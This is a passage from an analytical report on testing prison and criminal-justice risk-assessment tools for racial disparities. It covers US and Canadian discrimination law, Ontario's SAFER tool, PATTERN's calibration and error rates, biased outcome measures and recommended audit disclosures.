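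*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is another obstacle to using statistics to prove discrimination in an individual decision. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey because he had not shown that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

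The Court reasoned in part that every jury is different and weighs many factors. That reasoning fits a prison formula poorly, because the formula applies the same rule to every prisoner, so a pattern in its results is direct evidence about how it would handle any one of them. Prisoners who challenged staff overrides would be closer to McCleskey's position, since different staff make those decisions for different reasons.

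### US law when only the records differ

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) is the main obstacle for someone whose only evidence is a composition difference. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, failed a written test much more often than White applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone was not enough to prove a constitutional violation. It called disproportionate impact relevant but "not the sole touchstone" of racial discrimination, in a passage that Nguyen and colleagues quote.

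A plaintiff could still use a transition gap as one piece of evidence about intent. Suppose a prison considered two thresholds that predicted violence equally well, ran a race-stratified test on both, and chose the one that moved more Black prisoners up. An email explaining that choice could matter more than the size of the gap. Showing that officials knew the consequences is not enough, because in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Court required proof that they chose a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

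Disparate-impact law does not require intent. A plaintiff typically has to identify a practice that burdens one group more than another. The defendant then has to justify the practice, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would meet the same need. This standard comes from particular statutes and regulations, so it doesn't apply everywhere.

For state prisons, the most relevant federal law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Federal agencies had written regulations that extended the ban to practices with discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. After that, prisoners with evidence of disparate impact had to rely on the federal government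 to enforce them.

The federal government has since withdrawn much of that support. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate-impact claims survive where Congress wrote them into law, as it did for employment, but this does little to help a prisoner challenging a security level.

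Even where disparate-impact law applies, the difference in actual security levels is usually more relevant than a transition gap. The law concerns the burden a practice actually imposes, and a hypothetical disciplinary report that would have raised a prisoner's level imposes no burden. A transition gap becomes direct evidence when the government has made the input change or plans to make it. For example, the Sentencing Commission's analysis of status points measured how two extra points from a real rule affected people's criminal history categories.

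### Adverse effects in Canadian law

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality before the law. A neutral rule can violate it even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Fraser v. Canada* (2020) concerned federal police officers who had shared jobs, most of them women with young children. They could not buy pension credits for the hours they had not worked, although officers who took unpaid leave could. The Supreme Court of Canada found that this restriction discriminated against women.

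In this report's terms, *Fraser* was about composition. The pension plan treated every job-sharer alike, but far more women than men shared jobs. The Court asked whether the plan had a disproportionate impact on a protected group and whether it imposed a burden that reinforced or worsened the group's disadvantage. The claimants did not have to prove that their sex had caused the impact.

Not every statistical gap is a violation. In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), the Court emphasised that the challenged law must itself have created or contributed to the disproportionate impact. A government can also try to justify a violation under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights.

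In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the federal prison service used psychological and risk-assessment tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court agreed that the service had breached its duty under federal law to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. But it rejected his discrimination claim under section 15 because the evidence did not show that the tools affected Indigenous prisoners disproportionately.

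The Correctional Service of Canada has continued to examine its tools since then. Its *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (2023) tests whether the scale used to set initial security levels makes valid predictions for Black men, which nobody had yet assessed. The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) also reviews the risk assessment and classification of Indigenous people since *Ewert*.

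### Ontario's SAFER tool

Ontario runs its own jails, so the federal law that helped Ewert does not apply to them. Since 2021 the province has used a tool called Security Assessment for Evaluating Risk, or SAFER. According to The Breach, a Canadian news outlet that obtained internal training documents, SAFER scores each prisoner from 0 to 100 using information such as arrests, charges and disciplinary records. The score determines whether the prisoner goes to minimum, medium or maximum security.

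An outside researcher built SAFER from ten years of prisoner data, looking for factors that predict violent or frequent misconduct. Ontario has not disclosed exactly how the tool works. About four in five people in the province's jails are awaiting trial, and it is unclear whether serious charges raise their scores before a court has decided them.

In February 2025 two law firms began a class action against the province. According to Goldblatt Partners' *Newell v Ontario* (2026), the statement of claim alleges that SAFER places Black prisoners in medium and maximum security at significantly higher rates than other prisoners, in violation of section 15. The claim seeks damages for Black prisoners whom SAFER placed at those levels. The Ontario Superior Court is due to consider on April 28, 2027 whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

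The best-known figures come from the criminologist Scot Wortley's analysis of government data. Black people are 5.4% of Ontario's population but were nearly 27% of prisoners in maximum security from 2022 to 2025, while White people are 63.3% of the population and were about 41%. Black people were therefore nearly eight times as likely as White people to be in maximum security.

These figures describe the whole justice system more than they describe SAFER, because they include racial differences in who goes to jail. Suppose SAFER scored 1,000 prisoners and put 400 of them in maximum security, of whom 108 (27%) were Black. If 270 of the 1,000 were Black, SAFER put 40% of both Black and other prisoners in maximum security. If only 200 were Black, it put 54% of Black prisoners there and 36.5% of the others. The population figures would be the same in both cases.

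The comparison alleged in the claim is the right one because it concerns people already in jail. The Breach also reports that, among women in jail over 16 months in 2024 and 2025, SAFER gave Black women a maximum-security level at more than twice the rate for White women.

In a training document, the provincial ministry acknowledged that Indigenous and racialised people face systemic discrimination in the justice system, and predicted that tools like SAFER "would likely contribute to the overrepresentation of Indigenous inmates in maximum security". Staff must therefore review an Indigenous prisoner's score if it is only just high enough for maximum security, and can lower the prisoner's security level. The ministry wrote that it was still evaluating whether adjustments were necessary for other groups.

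In a US case, this document would not prove intent, because it shows only that officials knew about a likely effect. A review available to one group would also be open to challenge as a racial classification. In Canada, the plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, and section 15 explicitly allows programmes that aim to improve conditions for disadvantaged groups. In their statement of claim, the plaintiffs cite the review to argue that Ontario could have reduced the harm to Black prisoners by adopting similar measures for them.

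The ministry did not answer The Breach's requests for comment. In its training document, it claims that SAFER predicts misconduct as accurately for Indigenous and racialised prisoners as for others, but gives no evidence. Ontario's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public services, received 126 complaints from prisoners about the tool, heard concerns about its effect on Black and Indigenous people, and noted that the ministry was reviewing the rollout. A coroner's panel called SAFER innovative in the Government of Ontario's *Actionable factors contributing to unsafe conditions in Ontario corrections custody facilities*, but also reported concerns about inequities.

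### What a race-stratified test could add in Ontario

The most useful test would measure the effect of what the plaintiffs say Ontario should have done, which is to extend the Indigenous review to Black prisoners. The review would help people just above the threshold for maximum security, so a tester could subtract a few points from everyone's score and count how many people of each race would drop to medium. If 150 of 1,000 Black prisoners in maximum security were close enough to the threshold to qualify for a review, and staff lowered the level of one in three, 50 would move to medium. The tester would need only scores, thresholds and race, so the province could supply the data without revealing how SAFER calculates a score.

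A tester with access to the tool could remove charges that had not led to a conviction. The Ontario Human Rights Commission found that Toronto police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate between 2013 and 2017, and that Black people were overrepresented in cases where the charges were later withdrawn. Suppose SAFER puts 50% of Black prisoners and 38% of White prisoners in maximum security. If removing unproven charges lowered those shares to 35% and 30%, the difference would fall from 12 percentage points to five. That would be good evidence that the tool's use of unproven charges contributed to the disparity, which is the kind of link that *Sharma* requires.

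The result would not show that the charges were unfounded or that they did not help predict misconduct. The province could accept the result and argue that using the charges was a reasonable way to protect staff and other prisoners. The plaintiffs would need other evidence to answer that argument, including evidence of how well the tool predicts misconduct for each group.

A test that added a disciplinary report to every record would be less useful. A large gap would show that one more report would raise Black prisoners' security levels more often than other prisoners', but the claim is about the levels SAFER has already assigned. A gap of zero would not help the province much, since Black prisoners could still be in maximum security more often. A race-substitution test that found no effect would not be a defence either, because a neutral rule can violate section 15.

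The Pennsylvania studies show why the plaintiffs should be cautious about testing a rebuilt model instead of SAFER. But their task is easier than it would be in Pennsylvania in one way, because the class action excludes any time when a prisoner's level came from a discretionary override. The plaintiffs can therefore focus on levels that came from the tool and avoid the override data, which are hard to interpret. Wortley found that 36% of overrides involved Black prisoners, but the data did not record whether staff had raised or lowered their levels.

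A test of the tool cannot show how a change of level affects a prisoner's life in jail. The level affects visits, programmes and living space. One prisoner's partner told The Breach that maximum security allowed one video visit a week, and that she believed medium security allowed two in-person visits behind glass. But the coroner's panel found that Ontario's jails are almost entirely set up for maximum security, so a prisoner whose score dropped to medium might stay in much the same conditions. To show how much harm the higher score had done, the plaintiffs would need records of how people lived at each level.

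## What further evidence would show where a difference comes from?

A transition test uses no information about how people behave after the tool has classified them. In the first example, where one more disciplinary report moved 500 prisoners up a level, the tester doesn't know whether they belong at the higher level. The transition rates would be the same whether prisoners with 11 points were twice as violent as those with 9 or no more violent.

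Other evidence is needed to show whether a category was accurate or justified. Records of later behaviour, natural experiments, data on people's circumstances and access to the tool's inner workings can each rule out a different explanation.

### Calibration and error rates

Prison officials might say that more Black prisoners are near or above a threshold because more of them are dangerous. Outcome data, such as records of later violence, can test that explanation.

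One check is whether the tool is calibrated by race, meaning that people with the same score or category have the outcome equally often, whatever their race. The other compares error rates between races. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool put in the higher category. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it put in the lower category.

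These two standards conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different overall rates of the outcome. Suppose a tool puts 1,000 Black and 1,000 White prisoners in high or low security:

| | Black prisoners | White prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High security, later violent | 300 | 120 |
| High security, not violent | 200 | 80 |
| Low security, later violent | 100 | 160 |
| Low security, not violent | 400 | 640 |
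| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The tool is calibrated, because 60% of prisoners in high security and 20% in low security are later violent in both groups. Yet a peaceful Black prisoner is three times as likely as a peaceful White prisoner to be in high security. The reason follows from the definitions. If p is the base rate and v is the share of people in high security who are later violent, then:

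false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − false negative rate)

Two groups with the same v and the same false negative rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the tool makes no false positives.

This conflict was central to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS. According to *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool mistakenly rated Black defendants medium or high risk about twice as often as White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given rating meant a similar chance of reoffending for both races. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) cites Alexandra Chouldechova's proof that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when base rates differ.

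Unequal error rates alone are weak evidence of bias, and calibration does not prove fairness. A prison could ignore everything that distinguishes safer Black prisoners from more dangerous ones and assign them all the group's average risk, and the scores would still be calibrated.

The most relevant outcomes for a transition gap are those of people near the threshold, because they are the ones who move. An average over everyone in high security can mislead because of infra-marginality. In the example with a 10-point threshold, a tester would compare later violence among Black and White prisoners who had 8 to 11 points.

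### PATTERN

The federal prison system publishes outcome data by race for its Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). The tool estimates the risk of reoffending after release, and its published scoring guide has no item for race. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete, and those whom PATTERN rates minimum or low risk can earn five more.

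The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The law requires a review every year, but this was the latest PATTERN revalidation on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page in January 2026. The reviewers calculated scores from old records and followed people for three years. The review defines recidivism as a new arrest, except for most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody.

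| Men, general recidivism tool | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism within three years | 50% | 43% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% |
| Recidivism among those rated medium or high | 66% | 72% |

The different base rates explain only part of the gap in false positives. Suppose 72% of the Black men rated medium or high had also reoffended, and the false negative rate had stayed at 23%. The formula then gives a false positive rate of about 31%, which is well above the White rate but ten points below the actual rate for Black men.

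The tool is also not calibrated. In the published counts, recidivism was lower for Black men than for White men at every risk level, including 55% against 63% at medium risk and 76% against 80% at high risk. Among men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend. The tool therefore overpredicts their risk relative to White men's, although changing a prisoner's recorded race could not change the score.

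The results for women are harder to justify with base rates. Black women had a lower recidivism rate than White women (27% against 34%), but the tool rated a slightly larger share of them medium or high risk (21% against 20%).

PATTERN's separate tool for violent recidivism underrates Black men's risk relative to White men's. Among men with the same violence score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than White men to have a new arrest for violence. A prisoner needs a minimum or low rating on both tools to earn the extra credit, so it is incomplete to say that PATTERN overrates Black men. The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal predictions its leading concern about PATTERN.

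### When the recorded outcome is biased

A tool can pass a calibration test because the recorded outcome has the same bias as the tool. Suppose 30% of Black people and 30% of White people reoffend, but police arrest 60% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the White ones. A tool that predicts an 18% risk for Black people and 12% for White people will match the arrest records exactly, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

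Bias of this kind would make the PATTERN result for general recidivism worse. The tool predicts more new arrests for Black men than occur, relative to White men with the same score. If those arrests already overstate how often Black men reoffend, the tool overstates it even more. The same bias could shrink or reverse the result for violence, especially since that category includes weapons offences, and arrests for these may depend on whom police search. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions rather than arrests. That would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it would still miss offences that police never noticed.

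*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses this problem to challenge the idea that making a tool fairer makes it less accurate. If arrests measure crime badly, a tool that predicts arrests less well may predict crime better. The paper also concludes that regression models such as COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in their training data.

Their first argument is sound, although someone still has to show that a particular change brings predictions closer to actual crime. Their second is less convincing as a claim about COMPAS, because the file they call its training data is ProPublica's record of defendants whom COMPAS had already scored in 2013 and 2014. That file can show how the scores relate to race and later arrests, but not what data the developers used to build the tool.

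Prison misconduct records have a similar weakness. In a draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) examined 40,170 bookings at a New Mexico jail from 2021 to 2024. The jail uses COMPAS to recommend minimum, medium or maximum security. Staff recorded at least one infraction in 9.9% of minimum-security bookings, 16.6% of medium and 26.6% of maximum.

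Much of that difference reflects how long people stayed in jail. The average stay was 22 days in minimum security and 63 in maximum. For every 1,000 people held for 30 days, there were 235 infractions in minimum security, 240 in medium and 276 in maximum. Given one booking with an infraction and one without, COMPAS ranks them correctly about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Severson considers this accuracy fair by the usual standards and supports keeping the tool.

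The draft reports results by age and sex but not by race, so it cannot show whether a security level means the same thing for Black and White prisoners. Adding race to the tables would help, but the outcome measure would still be a problem. More than a quarter of the infractions the jail upheld were for disobedience, insubordination or disruptive conduct, which leave a lot to an officer's judgement, while 12% were for violence. The main measure also counts infractions the jail later dismissed, which were 20% of the total according to the draft's text and 52% according to one of its tables.

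Severson acknowledges that staff use discretion in reporting and that enforcement varies between housing units and shifts. A better test of racial bias would use outcomes that depend less on an officer's decision to file a report, such as injuries that needed medical treatment. Such injuries would cover far less misconduct, but an auditor could compare them with the disciplinary record. If Black and White prisoners caused similar numbers of injuries but Black prisoners had twice as many reports for violence, the reports would be a poor basis for scoring prisoners or validating the score.

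### When the security level changes the outcome

High security may prevent some of the violence that the tool predicted. A prisoner who would have attacked someone in low security but could not under close supervision then looks like a false positive.

Suppose the table of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White prisoners shows what everyone would do in low security, and that high security prevents half of the violence. Of the 300 Black prisoners in high security who would have been violent, 150 now appear peaceful, as do 60 of the 120 such White prisoners. The recorded false positive rate rises to 47% for Black prisoners and 18% for White prisoners, and the gap grows from 22 percentage points to 29. High security prevented the same share of violence in both groups, but it made the tool look more unequal because more Black prisoners were held there.

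Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose measuring errors against what would have happened under a baseline decision, such as low security. They prove that a tool that is fair by the usual measure will generally not be fair by this counterfactual measure, except under strong conditions. In their experiments, methods that made tools fairer by the usual measure sometimes made them less fair by the counterfactual one.

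To estimate what would have happened, the file must record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and each kind of prisoner must have had some chance of getting the baseline decision. A prison may not meet these conditions. For example, a strict formula gives a prisoner with 25 points no chance of low security. Staff overrides create some exceptions, but prisoners whose security level staff lowered are probably safer than others with the same score.

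### Natural experiments

Near-random assignment can solve part of this problem. New York City courts assign bail judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this assignment to compare Black and White defendants who were equally likely to miss court or face a new arrest if released.

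The difficulty is that a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done. The researchers show that they need only one missing number for each race, the share of all defendants who would commit such misconduct if released. An invented example shows why:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
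| Judge releases, and they commit misconduct | 120 | 165 |
| Judge releases, and they do not | 640 | 525 |
| Release rate, all defendants | 76% | 69% |
| Release rate, those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 55% |
| Release rate, those who would not | 80% | 75% |

Court records contain every figure needed to calculate the last two rows except those in the first row. The overall gap is seven points, but the gap among defendants who would behave the same way is five. The other two points arise because a larger share of the Black defendants in the example would commit misconduct.

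To estimate the first row, Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient judges. If a judge released everyone in a group, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the group's average risk, but no such judge exists. If 16% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 80%, and 18% do when judges release 90%, extending the trend in a straight line gives an estimate of 20% for a judge who releases everyone.

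In the real data, judges released White defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, remained when the researchers compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers call this disparate impact but note that their evidence might not be enough to win a legal case. Adjusting for features such as criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points, which shows how controlling for too much can hide a disparity.

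The study shows that a difference in risk does not explain the whole release gap. This conclusion depends on the extended trend being accurate and on misconduct being the right measure, and new arrests may be biased. The study also examines only the bail decision, not earlier decisions by police.

A prison formula has no strict and lenient versions for different prisoners, so nothing plays the judges' part in the scoring itself. Other parts of the system might offer something similar:

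- Counsellors who recommend overrides could stand in for judges if the prison assigns new arrivals to whoever is free. This would help to show whether the counsellors treat equally risky Black and White prisoners differently.
- Officers on rotating shifts could reveal unequal reporting. Suppose that in one housing unit, some officers write up 5% of both groups in a month, while others write up 12% of Black prisoners and 6% of White prisoners. The gap would then depend on who was on duty, although the second set of officers might be noticing minor misconduct that really is more common among Black prisoners.
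- The threshold could show how a security level affects behaviour. Prisoners with 19 and 20 points are nearly alike, but only the second group goes to high security. A large difference in their later violence would probably come from the level.

Researchers would first have to check that the assignment is arbitrary. Some counsellors may specialise in gang members, and staff who want to keep someone out of high security may find a reason to record 19 points instead of 20.

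### Causes outside the tool

People with the same score can still have different outcomes because of what happens to them later. Han and colleagues looked for such differences among 8,690 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by comparing how long Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS risk rating (low, medium or high) went without a new arrest.

The test compares actual arrests with expected arrests. If 100 Black and 100 White defendants are still free on a given day and police arrest two of them, one arrest from each group is expected. The researchers added up the differences between actual and expected arrests over time. They then shuffled the race labels within each rating 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance could produce. Because they used the largest difference at any point in the follow-up, checking many dates did not raise the risk of a false positive.

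The researchers found no significant difference in new arrests between Black and White defendants rated medium or high risk. Among those rated low risk, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often, and the difference became statistically detectable at day 270. By the end of the study, 23% of the Black defendants and 17% of the White defendants rated low risk had a new arrest. The result held when the researchers compared people with the same score from 1 to 10, and when they moved a tenth of the Black low-risk defendants to medium risk and a tenth of the White medium-risk defendants to low risk.

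The evidence took nine months to become strong enough to show a difference, but the difference may have begun earlier. A study that stopped after six months might have concluded that there was none.

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release, or differences in policing, may be responsible, but they did not measure any of these. They assume that race has no direct effect on the time to a new arrest once the score and a person's circumstances are fixed, so they attribute any remaining difference to circumstances. But a score that left out a useful personal characteristic could produce the same pattern. Adjusting for the other characteristics in the file left most of the difference in place, which narrows the possible explanations but does not show which is correct.

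The result is evidence against blaming the algorithm alone. Changing how COMPAS weighs criminal history would not change whether defendants have housing or how heavily police patrol their neighbourhoods. An equivalent prison study would follow Black and White prisoners with the same score until their first disciplinary report, and record their housing unit, job and visits. If the racial difference disappeared among prisoners in the same unit, the prison should examine how it assigns and runs those units before it rewrites the formula.

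### What inside access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can submit records to a tool and see the results, but can't see how the tool produces them. The auditor can therefore measure a transition gap, but often can't explain it with this access alone.

PATTERN's general tool for men has 14 items, whose categories combine in about 106 million ways. Someone who knows that the tool only adds points, and can see the total, needs just 44 well-chosen records to work out every item's points. Without knowing that it only adds points, the same person could test thousands of records and still not rule out that an untested combination gets special treatment. This can happen, as with the models mentioned earlier whose reliance on race was hidden from an explanation method.

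The feature list shows which proxies to look for and which inputs a rebuilt model lacks. Missing inputs weakened the Pennsylvania studies. The list does not show how much weight each feature has. For example, the company behind COMPAS has published the variables in each risk scale but not their weights, which, as Severson notes, limits outsiders' ability to replicate the scores.

The code can show that a tool doesn't work as its designers intended. When independent reviewers examined PATTERN's data and code, they found mistakes in how the tool scored, coded and defined some items. The Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* included corrected score ranges, and the Department later rebuilt the tool. Reviewers with only the outputs would have seen what the faulty version did, but they would have had no correct version to compare it with.

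Documents about daily use can also show that a tool is scored differently in practice than in its validated version. The validated version of PATTERN counts prisoners on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as not taking part, but the Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled. On the women's general tool, counting them as enrolled lowers the score by three points, enough to move a woman with 39 to 41 points from medium to low risk.

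Training data can show when a difference arose. After the Department rebuilt PATTERN, its consultants repeated their racial comparison on the original 2019 data and found much the same result, which ruled out the rebuilding as the cause. Researchers can also use training data to see who is missing and how the developers defined the outcome.

Design records show which alternatives the developers considered. According to the National Institute of Justice, PATTERN's developers removed two items they believed worsened racial disparities. The Attorney General also changed the thresholds in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Neither choice is visible in the current tool's outputs. Such records could also be evidence of intent in court.

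Override logs separate the tool's decisions from those of staff. In Bernalillo County, staff overrode 3,527 of 73,992 classifications, and the jail has 14 approved reasons for doing so. The low rate mainly shows that staff follow the tool, though Severson treats it as a sign of objectivity and leaves overridden cases out of the main analysis. A useful log would record the prisoner's race, the original and final levels, the reason for the override, and whether policy required it.

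### What a study should publish

A race-stratified test should give readers enough to check its interpretation as well as its arithmetic. The most important items are these:

| What to publish | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The population, dates and exclusions, by race | Whether the choice of records created the gap |
| The source of the race labels | How far mislabelling could change the result |
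| The exact input change, including linked fields, and every other change tried | Whether both groups got the same change, and whether the gap is one of many attempts |
| Whether the model is the real tool or a rebuilt one, and how well a rebuilt one matches | Whether the result applies to actual decisions |
| A full transition table for each race | Ceiling effects, direction of movement and the choice of denominator |
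| Scores before the change by race, without any points for race, and the thresholds | How much of the gap is a composition difference |
| Results for matched records, and how many people had no match | Whether equal records get equal responses |
| The decomposition of the gap with each race as the reference group | Whether the conclusion depends on that choice |
| Race-substitution results, with changes in each direction counted separately | Whether the model uses race directly, including effects that cancel out |
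| Confidence intervals and results from repeated runs | Whether chance or randomness could explain the gap |
| Outcomes by race and score, with a definition of the outcome | Calibration, error rates and possible bias in the outcome |
| Overrides by race, direction and reason | Whether staff widened or narrowed the gap |

Researchers who have only a rebuilt model, or no outcome data, can still produce a useful study if they state what is missing and limit their claims accordingly. If a table would identify individual prisoners, the prison can combine small groups or let an independent auditor see the full table.

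The scores and thresholds are the most useful evidence for separating composition from unequal treatment. In the earlier race-blind example with thresholds at 4 and 7 points, a reader who had them could reproduce both transition rates and see that composition explains the whole gap.

Suppose a study of another tool with the same thresholds reports transition rates of 65% for Black people and 45% for White people, and its table shows that both groups had that example's White distribution before the change. A race-blind tool would have moved 45% of each group, so this one responds differently to equal records. It would produce exactly these rates if a disciplinary report added three points for Black people and two for White people.
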